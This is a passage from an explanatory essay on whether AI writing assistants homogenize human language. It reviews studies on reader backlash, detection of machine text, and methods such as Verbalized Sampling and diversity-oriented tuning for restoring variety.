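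This is a correlation in a small sample, and only for a few sounds. Vowels showed no link with television. For another London feature, "bruvver" for "brother", the link disappeared when the researchers left out one unusually innovative boy. The teenagers also found it very hard to imitate the characters on request, and they used the London forms more than the characters did, so simple copying can't be the explanation. In the University of Glasgow's *Watching television can be a factor in accent change*, the researchers call for larger samples and closer study of how the effect works.

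Stuart-Smith explains that linguists have long accepted that people pick up words and catchphrases from the media. They disagree about whether the media also affect pronunciation and grammar, which seem to change mainly as people adjust to each other in conversation. The spread of "delve" through podcasts is therefore the kind of change television could already cause, and it is weak evidence that grammar will change too.

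The comparison with television fails in two ways. A chatbot answers its user, and in Yakura and colleagues' experiment people kept using a chatbot's word after talking to it. A chatbot can also write for its user, which television never did. When someone sends a paragraph that a model wrote, the written record changes even if the sender's habits don't. So the history of broadcasting gives some reason to expect speech to stay varied, but little reason to expect the same of writing.

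### Whether readers and writers push back

Trott raises the possibility, which he calls the polarization hypothesis, that people will start to avoid language that sounds like a model's. This would require readers who dislike such prose or writers who make an effort to avoid it.

Some readers clearly dislike uniform writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) analyzed 863 one- to three-star reviews of Amazon bestsellers. Reviewers suspected AI authorship in 4.4% of them, and in 13 of the 37 reviews of books about generative AI. Some pointed to concrete evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist, but others used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow, formulaic writing. That insult could push human authors away from formulas too. It is less certain that such complaints hurt sales, because the book with the most of them still averaged 4.1 stars.

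In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), 64% of participants said they judged posts partly by whether they sounded like AI. Those participants rated AI-altered posts as slightly less trustworthy, while people who disagreed rated them as slightly more trustworthy. The link is weak and doesn't show that suspicion caused the lower ratings.

Readers react more strongly when told that a model was involved. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) reports that many then saw the author as less credible or as lazy, and some felt that less of the author's own intention came through. But when Röttger and colleagues showed unlabelled paragraphs to 8,798 further readers, those readers trusted the AI-assisted writers more.

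The backlash therefore depends on people recognizing machine-written text, and most are poor at it. Trott describes a small test in which four people with little experience of language models identified machine-written articles 57% of the time, close to chance, while five frequent users managed 93%. More readers may improve as they use models more, but the signs they look for keep changing, as the decline of "delve" suggests.

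Most writers seem content with AI versions of their writing. Participants in Röttger and colleagues' main study preferred the AI version to their own paragraph 63% of the time and edited it only 23% of the time. In a follow-up with 669 writers, some saw warnings, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings did not change how often people edited or which version they chose.

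The threat of being caught may not change much either. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, told 12 of 21 writers that software would check their work for AI. Judges who compared pairs of texts picked the warned writer's as the human one 54% of the time, only slightly above chance. The 1,999 judgments concern just 41 texts, so a few unusual ones could account for the difference. The two groups' texts did not differ on any measure of style, and most of the text from both groups matched the chatbot's answers almost word for word. Unlike college students, however, writers who got caught faced no penalty.

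Many people now regard the em dash as a sign of machine writing, but medical researchers, at least, were not yet avoiding it in 2025. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) reports that its use in the discussion sections of clinical preprints roughly tripled after chatbots arrived. By the third quarter of 2025, 23.5% of the preprints contained an em dash in that section.

Even people who try to restore their own style succeed only in part. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited machine-written drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows and apologies. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style by about half a standard deviation. The edited texts still resembled the model's writing more than the person's unassisted writing, though part of that gap may be because each person's unassisted texts were for different occasions. Different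 people's edited texts were also much more alike than the texts they wrote alone. Yet participants thought their edited drafts represented them as well as their own writing did, so they had no reason to keep editing.

### Asking for several answers

If writers won't correct the sameness themselves, the models could offer more variety. One method needs only a different request. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, start from the people who rate answers during tuning, who tend to prefer familiar text. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, and found that the more predictable answer tended to get the higher score for helpfulness. They describe the reward as

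reward = true quality + α × log(base model's probability of the answer)

where α is the strength of the taste for familiar text. If β is the penalty for drifting from the base model, then among equally good answers the tuned model's probabilities are proportional to

(base model's probability)^γ, with γ = 1 + α ÷ β

If α equals β, γ is 2, and tuning squares the odds between two phrasings, as a low temperature can. Raters can't be the whole cause of the lost diversity, though. In one family of models that Zhang and colleagues tested on poems, diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after training on sample answers, then to 10.8% after training on preferences. Most of the loss came before the training on preferences, which agrees with Fortier and colleagues' results on metaphors.

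The remedy is to ask a model for five answers with the probability of each, instead of one. The idea is that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, while a model asked for a set with probabilities gives answers closer to the range the base model learned. When asked in the ordinary way for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", one model wrote three times about a woman called Elara who had vanished from her bed. With the new request, it wrote about an email from an old friend, the last star going out and a DJ who collapses in mid-song. In the poem test, the tuned model kept 66.8% of its base model's diversity with this method and 23.8% with ordinary requests.

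People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer at a time | Five answers at once | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for five at once. An independent test raises more doubt about the value of the probabilities. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), researchers asked GPT-4o simple questions with many valid answers and allowed it up to 100 answers. Coverage was 92.8% with a plain request for all the answers and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%.

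The method takes more computing and more of the user's time, and smaller models write somewhat worse with it. It already works in ordinary chatbots, but it only helps people who know to ask for it and want to read five versions of an email. If they all pick the most conventional version, their emails will still be alike. The tests also provide more evidence about content than about grammar. In simulated conversations, the method made a model's replies more varied, but they remained harder to read than people's.

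### Training for variety

Changing the model itself would help people who never ask for variety. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes a way to do this without further training. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and the method restores some of these layers to their state before tuning. In three families of models, this produced a wider range of answers to open-ended questions while keeping them accurate, and it also worked with Verbalized Sampling. Only developers and people who run open models can use this method.

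*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes several changes to training that weaken a model's tendency to produce a single answer. Spectrum Tuning trains a model on many valid answers, DivPO keeps rare answers as long as they are good, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. *Improving Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models with Possibility Exploration Fine-Tuning* (Mai and Carson-Berndsen, 2025) points out that many existing techniques suit only particular tasks or make the model slower and more expensive to run.

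Sourati and colleagues' deeper objection is that such training may change only the surface of the text, and that nobody knows whether the added variety resembles the variety among real people. A model could learn to write a complaint in ten styles, none of which sounds like anyone in Glasgow or Pune. Companies publish too little about their tuning for outsiders to know whether any popular chatbot uses these methods.

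Training on the text of a particular person or community avoids that objection, because the variety comes from real writers. It can also take few resources, as Dawkins and colleagues showed with tweets, and it preserves every style in the mathematical model by Thejaswi and colleagues. But a person has to have written enough and be willing to share it, and Tobias Weinberg censored himself once software was storing his words. Popular chatbots offer a weaker version, which puts guidance in the prompt instead of retraining the model. ChatGPT has let users save instructions about style since 2023, and Claude has accepted samples of a user's writing to imitate since 2024.

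Röttger and colleagues found that prompts are not always enough to stop models from making writers' opinions seem more extreme. A 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's stance had no reliable effect. They then trained a reward model on their readers' ratings and used it to pick, from several versions written by the chatbot, one that kept closer to the writer's stance. This reduced the distortion, but writers accepted the results less often. A company that judges its product by how often people accept its text would have little reason to make that change, even though the writers said they wanted to keep their own stance.

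### Suggesting less

A writing tool could also leave the wording to the writer. Baumler and colleagues cite research in which people who cared about their own voice welcomed a model's help with planning but resisted its help with phrasing. In the essay trial on money and happiness, a chatbot's advice seemed to change style less than text it wrote, but participants chose how much help to take. A better test would randomly assign writers a tool that only comments or one that drafts, then compare how alike the finished texts are within each group.

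People can already ask a chatbot only for comments, but autocomplete offers wording whether or not the writer wants it. Showing fewer suggestions would slow most people down somewhat and leave more typing errors, as in the experiment with photo captions. Others would lose much more, since someone who types two words a minute with their eyes may need a suggested sentence to join a conversation at all. If fewer suggestions became the default, users would therefore need a setting to turn the rest back on.
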